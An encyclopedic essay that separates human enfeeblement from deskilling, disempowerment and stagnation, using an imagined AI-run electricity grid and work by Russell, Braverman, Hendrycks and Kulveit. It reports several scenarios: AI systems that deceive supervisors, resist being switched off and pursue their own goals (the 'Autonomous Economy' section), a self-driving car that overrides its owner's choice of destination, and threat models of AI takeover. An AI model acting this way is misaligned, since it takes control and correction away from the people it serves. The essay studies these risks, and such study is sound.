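# How human enfeeblement differs from deskilling, disempowerment and civilizational stagnation

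## Losing skills, competence, power and progress

Human enfeeblement is a possible long-term effect of relying on machines, in which people hand over so much of their work that they can no longer run the things they depend on. The term appears mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) restates Russell's worry as the gradual loss of the knowledge and know-how people need to maintain their civilization. Three related ideas appear in the same discussions. Deskilling is the loss of particular skills by people who had them, or the redesign of jobs so that they need less skill. Disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over what happens to them or their society. Stagnation is a lasting halt, or near-halt, in a civilization's technological, scientific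 or moral progress.

Writers often treat enfeeblement, deskilling, disempowerment and stagnation as the same thing, understandably, since one can lead to another. Some definitions also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, counts the erosion of human agency as part of enfeeblement. But each loss can happen without the others, as the example of an electricity grid shows.

### One grid, four losses

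Suppose a country hands its national grid to an AI system, under a board elected by voters. The board decides how cheap the power should be and how much of it may come from gas. The AI does the work, which is mostly balancing supply and demand. At every moment, power stations must feed in about as much electricity as customers draw, or the frequency of the current drifts and equipment starts to disconnect automatically.

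Parts of the fictional country's arrangement exist today. NLR, a US national laboratory, notes that many portions of a grid already respond to faults without human intervention. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Argonne National Laboratory, also in the US, has built an AI "co-pilot" called GridMind that works through problems alongside grid operators, whereas the fictional country leaves the operators out.

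In one version of the story, the engineers forget how to balance the load by hand after ten years of watching the AI do it. This is deskilling, and it is a loss to the engineers and a problem for their employer. But the country may still have retired staff or university lecturers who can do the job and could teach it.

In another version, nobody left in the country can restart the grid. Restarting a grid from nothing, called a black start, is hard because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with the few units that can start unaided, build small powered sections called islands around them, and join the islands once their frequencies match. Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, after power failed across both mainlands at 12:33. It was the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E,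 the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first black-start attempts failed. Eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30, but the Spanish grid was not fully restored until 04:00 the next morning.

An operator may need this skill once in a career, or never, so it survives only if somebody arranges practice. In North America, NERC does this by writing reliability rules for the grid. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2016), a draft standard, requires grid companies to train their control-room operators in restoration at least every 15 months and to have each black-start unit tested at least once every three years. A companion rule, *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, adds two restoration drills a year. Suppose the fictional country drops all of this because the AI can handle a restart. The last people who have practised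 one retire, and the technical college closes the course. The country now has a society-wide competence loss, meaning that no group or institution in it can still perform, repair or teach the function.

Enfeeblement is a society-wide loss of competence that results from delegating to machines and leaves the society dependent on them. A society is dependent if no substitute, human or machine, could take over in time. If the country kept a second, separate AI that could also restart the grid, it would not depend on the first one, though its people would be just as ignorant. Help from abroad also counts as a substitute. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from the EU's agency for energy regulators (ACER), records that the two countries got their power back partly through lines to France and Morocco. An island with the same gap in its knowledge but no such connections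 would be worse off.

People could be disempowered even if the engineers kept all their skills. This would happen if the AI, or the company that maintains it, ignored the board. The board might vote to keep more plants in reserve, but the same plants would run as before. Plenty of people in the country could still balance the load or restart the grid, but nobody would give them access to the controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the largest-scale version, in which people might stay numerous and prosperous but lose any real influence over the direction of their civilization. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, so dependence or a temporary handover does not qualify. Lost skills, lost competence and a halt to progress can also be either permanent or temporary.

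The loss in the last version is the hardest to notice. The lights stay on, the board gets what it votes for, and the engineers know their trade, but the grid never improves again. A century later, it wastes as much power and fails as often as it does today. Civilizational stagnation is the same kind of loss across a whole civilization's technology, science and morals.

### Three distinctions

Ability differs from power. The engineers who aren't allowed near the controls know how to run the grid but have no say in how it runs. The board never knew how to balance a load, but it had power while the AI obeyed it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, makes the same distinction, stating that the disempowerment it measures "concerns outcomes, not capacities".

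Skill can still give people power through what is often called leverage, the influence they have because others need their work, taxes, consent or cooperation. Grid engineers who threaten to strike have leverage while the grid can't run without them. They lose it once an AI can run the grid, even if they keep all their skills.

An individual's loss of skill also differs from a society's. *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling*, an essay on AI at work, treats deskilling separately for individuals, organizations and societies. Every engineer in one control room can forget a procedure that engineers elsewhere in the country still know. A country can also lose a procedure that no individual forgot, if those who knew it retire and newcomers never learn it. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) predicts a similar pattern among doctors, with later generations more likely to lack the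 old skills than the first generation to work with AI.

Organizations fall between individuals and whole professions. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) retells the case of a company that relied on highly automated accounting software. Its accountants, and so the company as a whole, became unable to carry out one accounting process without the software, and disruption followed when the company replaced it with a less automated package. The company lost competence, but accountancy hardly did, since accountants elsewhere could presumably still do the work.

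The remaining distinction is between human competence, which is a level, and progress, which is a rate. Stagnation concerns the rate. One could measure competence at a single point in time by switching off the AI and having the engineers run the control room, but measuring progress requires comparing two dates. If an AI redesigned and improved the grid every year while the engineers understood less and less of it, competence would fall as the civilization advanced. Conversely, a guild that trains each apprentice to the master's standard but builds the same clock for two hundred years keeps its competence and makes no progress.

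### Two senses of deskilling

Much of the debate about deskilling goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman had worked as a coppersmith and pipefitter before going into publishing, and the book is about what managers had done to jobs like those. His main example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management".

In Taylor's day, a machinist worked from a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in lathe work alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. In 1880, at the Midvale Steel Company, he began experiments that lasted twenty-six years and included between 30,000 and 50,000 recorded tests. He condensed the results into a kind of slide rule that gave the best settings for each step. From then on, his machinists followed instructions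 based on the data instead of relying on their own experience.

Braverman found three principles in this. Managers gather the knowledge that workers have built up and turn it into rules, so that the work no longer depends on the workers' skill. They move the planning from the workshop to a separate office, a step Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Then they use their "monopoly over knowledge" to control each step of the job.

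Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full possibilities only when less able, and therefore cheaper, men ran almost all the machines in the shop. A machinist who alone knows how to do the job can bargain over pay and pace, but he has little to bargain with if he follows an instruction card, because his employer can soon train somebody else to follow it. Braverman mentions that until 1824 British law forbade mechanics to take work abroad, which suggests how much industry once depended on what they knew.

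"Deskilling" in Braverman's sense is a claim about who is in charge as well as about skill, because managers remove the skill in order to control the work and make it cheaper. In his account, the knowledge moves from the shop floor to the planning office and production still needs both places, so society does not forget how to make things. He also says that craft declined in the period when industry was turning fastest to science, so he is not describing stagnation either.

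Historians and sociologists have disputed how far this account holds. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) records the criticism that it romanticizes craft work. In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster reports other criticisms, including that Braverman overemphasized deskilling, neglected reskilling, and gave too little attention to workers' own struggles. Crowston and Bolici cite a counterexample, a paper mill where automation let production workers control more of the process and take over some of their managers' functions. Such cases count against deskilling as a general law of industry, but the concept remains usable for jobs where deskilling does occur.

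The other sense of deskilling applies to a person rather than a job. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the gradual loss of a skill the learner once had, through long disuse while AI does the task. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when each decision to let the machine do the work is reasonable. In principle, the remedy is simply to start practising the skill again.

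Redesign and disuse can occur separately. Braverman describes farmers and peasants who came into factories where employers had already broken up the crafts. The jobs required less skill than before, but the newcomers lost no craft skill because they had never had it. A pilot, by contrast, may keep the same licence and formal duties but grow rusty at flying by hand. But redesign often leads to disuse. Crowston and Bolici, who define deskilling as a fall in the skill that the remaining human work requires, point out that people in such jobs lose the chance to build or maintain skills.

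The difference affects workers' bargaining power. If the board reduces the grid engineer's job to watching a screen and calling the supplier, the engineers lose that power even if they remember how to do the old job. An engineer who has grown rusty keeps it if the board cannot replace them.

### Competence with and without power

Since ability and power are different things, a person can have both, either or neither. A car journey supplies an everyday case of each.

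| | Has power over the journey | Has no power over the journey |
|---|---|---|
| **Can drive** | A driver alone in her own car | A licensed driver in the passenger seat, whose advice the person at the wheel ignores |
| **Cannot drive** | A taxi passenger who names the destination and can get out | A small child in the back seat |

So long as the AI obeys it, the elected board is like a taxi passenger. The passenger cannot drive, but he is comfortable as long as he can say where he wants to go, notice that the car is heading the wrong way, complain, and take another taxi. These are oversight skills, which people need to set aims for those who do the work, judge their results, and correct or replace them. A passenger who falls asleep in a strange city still has the right to choose the destination, but that right is less useful to him.

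That right is an example of formal control, the recognized right to decide, which may be a vote, a veto or ownership. Effective control is the ability to make outcomes follow one's own informed decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a similar distinction within firms and governments, between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. In its examples, the formal right stays intact while effective control is limited. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

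Effective control requires both making a decision and having that decision take effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. The grid board could fail on either count. It might approve a plan because the AI proposed it, without understanding the plan. The outcome would then follow the vote, but the vote would not be an informed decision. Or the board might understand the plan, vote for it, and find that nothing changes. One expert whom Wilden quotes thinks that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A board in that situation would have trouble even finding out which of the two failures had occurred.

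Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of decision. The board may control the price of electricity but not which plant runs at three in the morning, and it may be in control when the voters who elected it are not. Anyone who says that a society has lost control of its grid therefore has to specify who lost it and over which decisions.

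## The view that enfeeblement includes losing control

Some writers use "enfeeblement" for a single condition that combines lost know-how, dependence on machines and loss of self-government. On their view, a society that no longer knows how to run itself, and cannot do without the machines that run it, has also stopped governing itself. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how to keep AI under control, gives an influential version of this view.

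### Passengers on a ship run by machines

Russell begins by arguing that each generation has to relearn civilization's knowledge, because engineering books are useless until somebody reads and understands them. He estimates that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he explains that this assumes about ten years of learning per person. People made the effort because civilization would have collapsed without it.

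Machines that can both store the knowledge and act on it remove that need. A doctor goes through school, college, medical school and residency partly for money, partly for prestige and partly to help others. Russell expects the incentive to train to disappear once machines can do the work. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he argues that societies reward learning, with school grades, Nobel prizes and everything in between, mostly because they have needed competent people. He thinks the whole system might decay very rapidly without that need.

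Nobody gains much by spending years learning what a machine already knows, so each person who skips the training may be choosing sensibly. But if everyone reasons that way, Russell concludes, the human race will lose its autonomy, and people would become like passengers on an endless cruise run by machines. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that are reasonable for each person add up to a bad result for all.

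Russell moves quickly here from lost knowledge to lost autonomy. A taxi passenger who cannot drive still chooses the destination and can get out. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which Russell retells, offers one reason why people who let machines run things might be more like the passengers on the ship. In the story, a vast Machine meets every human need, and people understand it less and less. Engineering turns into ritual, so nobody can repair the Machine when it starts to break down. Kuno, the main character, complains that people built it to do their will and can no longer make it do so. Forster's characters lose control through ignorance because the Machine is failing and they have nothing else to turn to. If it had kept working and responding to commands, they would have been just as ignorant but not obviously powerless.

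In Russell's own account of enfeeblement, the machines still take orders. On the podcast he lists enfeeblement separately from the control problem, which is how to keep power over machines more capable than people. He thinks enfeeblement could happen even if somebody solved that problem. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, imagines well-designed machines that offer to stand back so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, so people build machines that are a little more helpful. In his everyday example, a machine tells its owner to tie his own shoelaces, and the owner uses his control over the machine to overrule it and avoid learning. *Human Compatible* also casts doubt on a future in which machines treat people as children forever, partly because children cannot switch their parents off.

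Russell's passengers therefore lose autonomy, which is not quite the same as control in the sense of having machines that obey. He values people deciding things for themselves, whatever the results. On the podcast, he says that machines might run a government better than people do, with less crime and more economic output, but that there would still be a dramatic loss of autonomy. By that standard, people lose some autonomy whenever they hand over a decision, even if they could take it back.

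Because he thinks the trouble starts when people lose their reason to learn, he wants a cultural movement that makes them value autonomy and ability for their own sake. He compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta, but admits on the podcast that he does not yet understand how such a culture would keep itself going.

### Which goes first, know-how or power?

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika have described enfeeblement in two papers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists it among eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes it as a possible result of competition between companies. The order of events differs between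 the two papers, and also between the main text and the appendix of the 2022 paper.

| Step | 2022, main text | 2022, appendix | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People delegate more and more important functions to machines | AI does more kinds of work faster and more cheaply than people | Companies replace workers with AI, and people hand over more functions for convenience |
| 2 | Know-how erodes | Organizations cede control to AI in order to keep up | Problems become so complex and fast that relying on AI even more seems the only solution |
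| 3 | Humanity loses the ability to govern itself and depends completely on machines | People become economically irrelevant and struggle to get back into automated industries | AI does nearly all intellectual work, and eventually physical work too |
| 4 | | People have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills | People have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills |
| 5 | | People grow enfeebled and have less control of the future | People lose their know-how and depend completely on AI |
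| 6 | | | Humanity is no longer in effective control |

In the 2022 main text, people first lose know-how, and with it self-government. In the other two versions, people give up power first and then lose their skills because they have little use for them. The 2023 passage begins, "Conceding power to AIs could lead to human enfeeblement."

The 2022 main text is also ambiguous. It describes know-how eroding and adds that "in this situation" humanity loses the ability to govern itself. This could mean that losing know-how causes the loss of self-government, or that these are two descriptions of the same situation, but evidence could support or refute only the causal reading.

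In the 2023 version, people seem to lose power twice, once at the start and once at the end. This makes sense if the two losses involve different kinds of power. A company that lets an AI set its prices gives up control of one task, but can take it back while somebody there still remembers how to do it. Once nobody does, the handover is hard to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also emphasizes whether people could undo the delegation in practice, rather than whether they keep a nominal right to.

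The order matters to anyone who wants to prevent enfeeblement. If know-how goes first, the board that runs the imaginary electricity grid should protect its engineers' skills by keeping up the restart drills and paying for the college course. People could then take over if the AI failed or the board wanted to replace it.

Now suppose competition makes people lose control before they lose their skills. Several companies supply the country's electricity, and those that let AI make the decisions can charge less. A company that keeps people in charge loses customers until it hands its decisions to AI too. Drills would not stop this. They might keep a few engineers in practice, but students would soon notice that the jobs no longer existed. Prevention would have to start with the handover itself, probably through rules that bind all the companies at once.

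Hendrycks and colleagues mostly propose remedies of this second type. They include safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions, international coordination and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI. None is a programme for maintaining skills, although people who oversee decisions would presumably get some practice.

The order also affects which warning signs to look for. If know-how goes first, engineers would fail their drills and courses would close. If power goes first, engineers might be as skilled as ever but no longer make the decisions, and a government that tested only their skills would miss the loss of power. Neither paper has evidence that settles the order, which may vary by industry.

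### Where selfish AI comes in

In all three sequences, people could end up helpless while machines still looked after them. "Autonomous Economy", a story in the 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, has a much worse ending. It begins with people letting AI draft their emails. Companies then automate whole departments, and their rivals have to follow. The AI systems increasingly deal with one another, too fast for people to keep up, so people hand over still more. Because AI does almost everything for them, people stop learning and lose the ability to look after and govern themselves. They also lose social skills, because AI companions never ask them to compromise. Some people come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, which makes the systems harder to turn off. In the end the systems pursue their own goals without regard for human wellbeing, with catastrophic results.

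This ending also depends on the premise that competition favours selfish AI. The argument for this premise starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's view that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI meets these conditions. Developers build many different systems, base the next generation on the most successful, and imitate their rivals' systems. If a system earns more because it deceives its supervisors or is hard to remove, companies will make more systems like it, even if nobody set out to build a deceptive AI.

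"Selfish" here covers any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, with or without malicious intent, so an AI that puts people out of work already counts. Selfish AI in this sense comes with automation, so it is hardly an extra premise. But the catastrophe requires systems that deceive people, protect themselves from being turned off and do harm. One can accept the story about lost skills and still doubt this part, perhaps because developers could test for such traits and reject the systems that have them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that if unselfish systems are less competitive, some companies will choose the selfish ones.

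An equation from the 2022 paper helps to show what enfeeblement contributes to the story:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, and are not meant for calculation. In "Autonomous Economy", the hazard is the selfish AI. Enfeeblement reduces people's ability to cope with it, since they can hardly turn off the systems that run the economy if they have forgotten how to run it themselves. Without the selfish AI, the same people would still be badly placed to deal with a disaster, but none would occur in the story. Hendrycks and colleagues would still object to such a future, because they do not think humanity would be flourishing in it.

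### Later versions of the combined view

Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is close to the gradual disempowerment thesis, on which people lose their influence little by little, but it assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. The AI makes better decisions than people do, so those who insist on deciding for themselves end up worse off. More and more people let it decide, and institutions start to prefer its decisions to human ones. People then get out of practice at deciding. Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the weather is dangerous. The owner loses the choice, even though the car may well be right about the risk.

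Krook's main analogy is conservatorship, in which a court decides that someone cannot manage their own affairs and appoints a guardian to do it for them. He fears that AI would put all of humanity under a conservatorship for its own good. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and work during her thirteen-year conservatorship.

The example fits only half of his argument. Krook notes that Spears continued to tour and choreograph dances at the time, so she lost power over her life while keeping skills that few people have. The owner of the self-driving car may also be an excellent driver. Both are cases of disempowerment, and both are bad even without deskilling.

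Krook supports the deskilling half of his argument with research about work. He cites a study by Kunst, using data from over 160 countries, which found that technological change had reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing, leaving workers nowhere to learn the skills. This fits the sequence in which the role disappears before the skill does. He also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Both studies are relevant to whether people lose skills, but neither tests whether losing them makes a society less able to govern itself.

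*The AI Risk Spectrum* explains more specifically how one loss could lead to the other. It defines enfeeblement as the "gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI systems". People who let AI plan their finances and careers may lose both the practical skills and the ability to recognize bad advice. The second loss is the important one for control, because people need that ability to oversee AI. Someone who can't tell that her accountant is bad has little choice but to trust him, and she then learns even less. According to the paper, this loop would become practically impossible to reverse beyond some point. But its evidence is much narrower than its conclusion, because it extrapolates from the effect of satellite navigation on spatial reasoning to judgment in general.

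The same definition also covers people who lose influence without losing any skill. When banks, hospitals and employers let AI make their decisions, people lose the human official who might have used some judgment on their behalf. If a bank turns down a loan applicant and nobody there can explain the decision or hear an appeal, she has less influence than before.

Experts disagree about which idea contains the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, roughly reverses the order in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Under the category "Loss of human agency and autonomy", it lists becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as one result, along with feeling disempowered.

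B. Scot Rousse changes the idea more radically in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. He credits Russell with seeing that the problem needs a cultural response, but thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Rousse thinks the deepest loss is the capacity to care, more than knowledge or autonomy. By "care" he means a set of skills through which things come to matter to people, not a feeling of affection. Care in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business as much as Doctors Without Borders cares about its own.

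Rousse describes four such skills. Receptivity is the capacity to be struck by something before calculating its use, as when people fall in love. Articulation is the skill of putting a vague concern into words. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognize a common form of mistreatment and organize against it. Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on a project or a person without guarantees. Coordination is the skill of making requests and promises and holding one another to them. People keep these skills only by using them, and an AI that drafts every message, picks the best option and arranges every meeting takes away the occasions to use them. Rousse therefore wants designers to ask whether a system helps people find their own words and make their own commitments, or does these things for them.

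This affects control in a way the other accounts mostly miss, because being in control requires goals as well as the means to achieve them. Suppose the members of a grid board understood every plan the AI gave them, and their orders always took effect, but they no longer cared whether power was cheap, clean or reliable. They would have no goals to pursue with their knowledge and authority. Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he does not measure whether AI is having this effect on anyone. But if he is right, people could become enfeebled in his sense while keeping their know-how, and teaching them more engineering would not help.

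### Should one word cover both losses?

The best argument for a combined term is that each loss makes the others worse. Suppose the grid engineers get out of practice. Now nobody can tell the board whether the AI's plans are sound, so it approves whatever the AI proposes. It then sees less reason to pay for engineers, and the good ones leave. After a few rounds of this, restoring only the engineers' skill or only the board's authority would achieve little, because the engineers would need a board that could give them back the controls, and the board would need engineers to carry out its orders. Doctors give a syndrome a single name for a similar reason, since its symptoms tend to occur together and treating just one may not be enough.

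If "enfeeblement" means losing both know-how and self-government, the claim that enfeebled people lose control is true by definition, so nobody has to provide evidence for it. Doctors, by contrast, had to observe patients to learn that the symptoms of a syndrome occur together. The word can also make evidence seem to prove more than it does. For example, somebody could show that drivers who use satellite navigation have a worse sense of direction, call this an early stage of enfeeblement, and appear to have found evidence that humanity is losing control of its future.

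The argument from feedback also counts against the definition it is meant to support, because we can only say that lost skill causes lost control if we can describe each without the other. Lost skill also does not always lead to lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* agrees that dependence can weaken effective control while formal authority stays in place, because an organization without a workable alternative will find it hard to intervene. But it denies that this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over can all make it easier to interrupt the AI.

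It is therefore clearer to treat loss of control as a possible consequence of enfeeblement than as part of its definition. The worry about feedback may well be correct, but those who hold the combined view then have to show that people who can no longer do the work also become unable to direct it.

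## The view that people can lose power without losing skills

People can lose the power to direct work that they could still do themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, think this might happen to humanity as a whole. In their scenario, companies, governments and the public keep choosing machines over people because the machines work better or more cheaply, and eventually it makes little difference what people want. This happens without an AI rebellion or a coup. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argues in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose power this way even if every AI faithfully did what its operators wanted.

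### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument has six claims. The first is that today's economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, although nothing guarantees that they always will. The second is that they do so because people steer them, both openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying to, because institutions run on human labour and thought. A government that wants to fight an unpopular war needs soldiers to fight it and workers to pay for it, and either group can hold back its effort. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

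The third claim is that institutions will serve people less as they need people less. People would lose leverage, and their votes and purchases would have less influence too. Most people's spending money comes from wages, so if the wages stop, companies will make fewer things for those people and more for whoever still has money. An election changes a government only if those in office accept the result, which they do partly because they would otherwise face strikes, unpaid taxes and police officers who stay at home. A government that did not need these people would have less to fear from ignoring them.

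The other three claims describe how things could get worse. Some institutions already reward what is bad for people, as when a website makes money from misleading headlines, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people. Institutions also affect one another, so a company that grows rich from automation can lobby for laws that permit more of it. Finally, if the economy, the state and culture all drift from what people want together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be global and permanent.

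The argument also covers culture, although nobody employs people to have one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response that is otherwise mostly critical, praises this part of the argument. Until now, a culture has had to keep its members productive enough to survive. A movement that taught people to stop farming would soon run out of followers, but it could last much longer if machines did the farming.

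The first claim is open to dispute. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the argument assumes institutions respond to people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, remedies that work through those institutions may fail. The rest of the argument could still hold, since people can lose influence even if they never had much.

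Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may grow richer. For example, machines might run nearly all of a booming economy while people live well on a small part of its output. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get what they need, which could eventually include food.

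### States that do not need their citizens

Some governments already depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, such as oil income, instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a precedent. A government that taxes wages gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed, while one that sells oil gains much less and can often afford to buy off people who complain.

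*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that gets most of its revenue from AI to rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries, but correcting it makes the comparison more useful. Many Saudis live comfortably on oil revenue but cannot vote their government out, so their position resembles relative rather than absolute disempowerment.

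The same paper proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, while governments still have some reason to care about the people who would benefit. The money could keep people out of poverty, but it would not restore their leverage. A state that relied on this tax would be the kind of rentier state the paper warns about.

Norway doesn't fit the thesis well. It found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. But its government still needs Norwegians to staff hospitals, pay income tax and defend the borders, and no oil state has yet shown what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

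A state could get to that point without abolishing any of its institutions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who officially still make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In such a state, humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty". The British monarch is already in a similar position. The tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't set the tax rates or decide how to spend the money.

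*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, is more optimistic. It expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and so have political remedies for problems that redistributing money cannot solve. This assumes that governments would still have to do what voters say, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and welcomes handing power to AI, provided that the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably acts in people's interests. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so they might get more of what they want by letting a better decision-maker take over.

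Both sides could agree that politicians don't lose power just by taking advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a sensible test of whether people still have power. They must be able, through their institutions, to shape a system's important aims, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements, but they don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of the system. A parliament that lets AI draft its laws would pass if it could reject a draft and get a different one.

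### Skilled people whom nobody needs

Most of this argument is not about skill. The fictional country's grid engineers lose their leverage once an AI can do their work, no matter how much they still know. If the AI costs a tenth of their wages, the grid company would even save money during a strike.

The same could happen to a whole population. Even if people were at least as skilled as they are today, they would lose leverage if machines did their work more cheaply. More training would help only if it made people better or cheaper than machines at something others would pay for.

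People may start to lose leverage long before machines can do everything. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If ten engineers with good assistants can do the work of a hundred, the other ninety lose their bargaining power, though the ten may gain some.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly objects that people would not all lose out in the same way. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own the companies and the computers, and AI could invest their money for them. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If AI were aligned, they could ask it for truthful advice, see that they were about to lose control, and coordinate to prevent it. The post therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few hands, and gives little reason to think that everyone would lose it.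 It offers a rough guess that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but it doesn't dispute how people would lose it. Most people own little capital, so they would lose their leverage whether the power went to machines or to shareholders. According to the post itself, the argument is much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few kept it. The owners might not be entirely safe either, because they would rely on the state to protect their property. If they lost it, they couldn't go back to work as people can today, because their labour would be worthless.

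### Giving up before the machines arrive

Kulveit and colleagues discuss skills mainly in terms of "anticipatory disinvestment". People who expect machines to take over a job have less reason to learn it, and employers and governments have less reason to teach it. A student who could qualify as a grid engineer in six years will study something else if she expects AI to be doing the job by then, even if no AI can do it yet.

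Such expectations can be partly self-fulfilling. If fewer people train as engineers, engineers may become scarce and expensive, which gives the grid company another reason to buy the AI. Russell also expects people to stop learning once they have no incentive to, but here the incentive disappears before the machines arrive. A country could even lose a skill because people believed a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

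Employers can produce the same result without any forecast. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies which replace junior staff with AI save money immediately but risk their supply of future experts. A law firm, for instance, can do without trainees for years before it runs out of partners. Its accounts would show the savings from the first month, but not the gradual loss of expertise.

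This argument tends to leave out the counteracting effect of wages. If engineers become scarce, their wages should rise and attract students back. This works only while companies still want engineers and someone is left to teach them. It is also slow, because the students must finish their courses first.

People therefore lose skills mostly because they have lost leverage or expect to lose it, and the lack of skills could then make the leverage harder to regain. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes how this might happen. Institutions come to see human judgment as a costly bottleneck and work around it. Each time they do, they get worse at exercising judgment, until people keep their votes and official powers but lack the expertise and social standing to contest what the AI decides. Sahoo blames "policy myopia", the habit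 of attending to conspicuous but minor problems and neglecting obscure but serious ones. The paper reasons about the future without measurements, but it does identify the skill that matters most here. Somebody has to be able to tell the AI that it is wrong, even if no engineer ever needs to restart a grid.

### Power over people and power to do things

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". He focuses mainly on AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions that AI might also make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, but leaves that possibility aside. His categories are still useful for the gradual scenario because they describe what people lose rather than how they lose it.

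Bales distinguishes two senses of power. One person has power over another to the extent that she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. A person has power to do things to the extent that she can take a broad range of actions. From these he derives two forms of disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over her players, but she does not dominate them if they have agreed to it and she uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a flourishing life, which takes food and shelter as well as friends and meaningful things to do. Bales adds a third form, disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilization.

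One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients can do more with their lives as well. Pessimists therefore can't conclude that people will lose power simply because AI will gain it. That would follow if AI gained illegitimate power over people, but the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek power-to. Pessimists need a further premise, such as that AI would take resources people need.

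Power-to also makes it hard to separate ability from power. If power is a capacity, then a woman who forgets how to drive loses some power by definition, and so does a country where everyone forgets how to restart the grid. Bales notes that one might analyse disenfranchisement, too, as a society's loss of power-over and power-to, which would make a society's competence part of its power.

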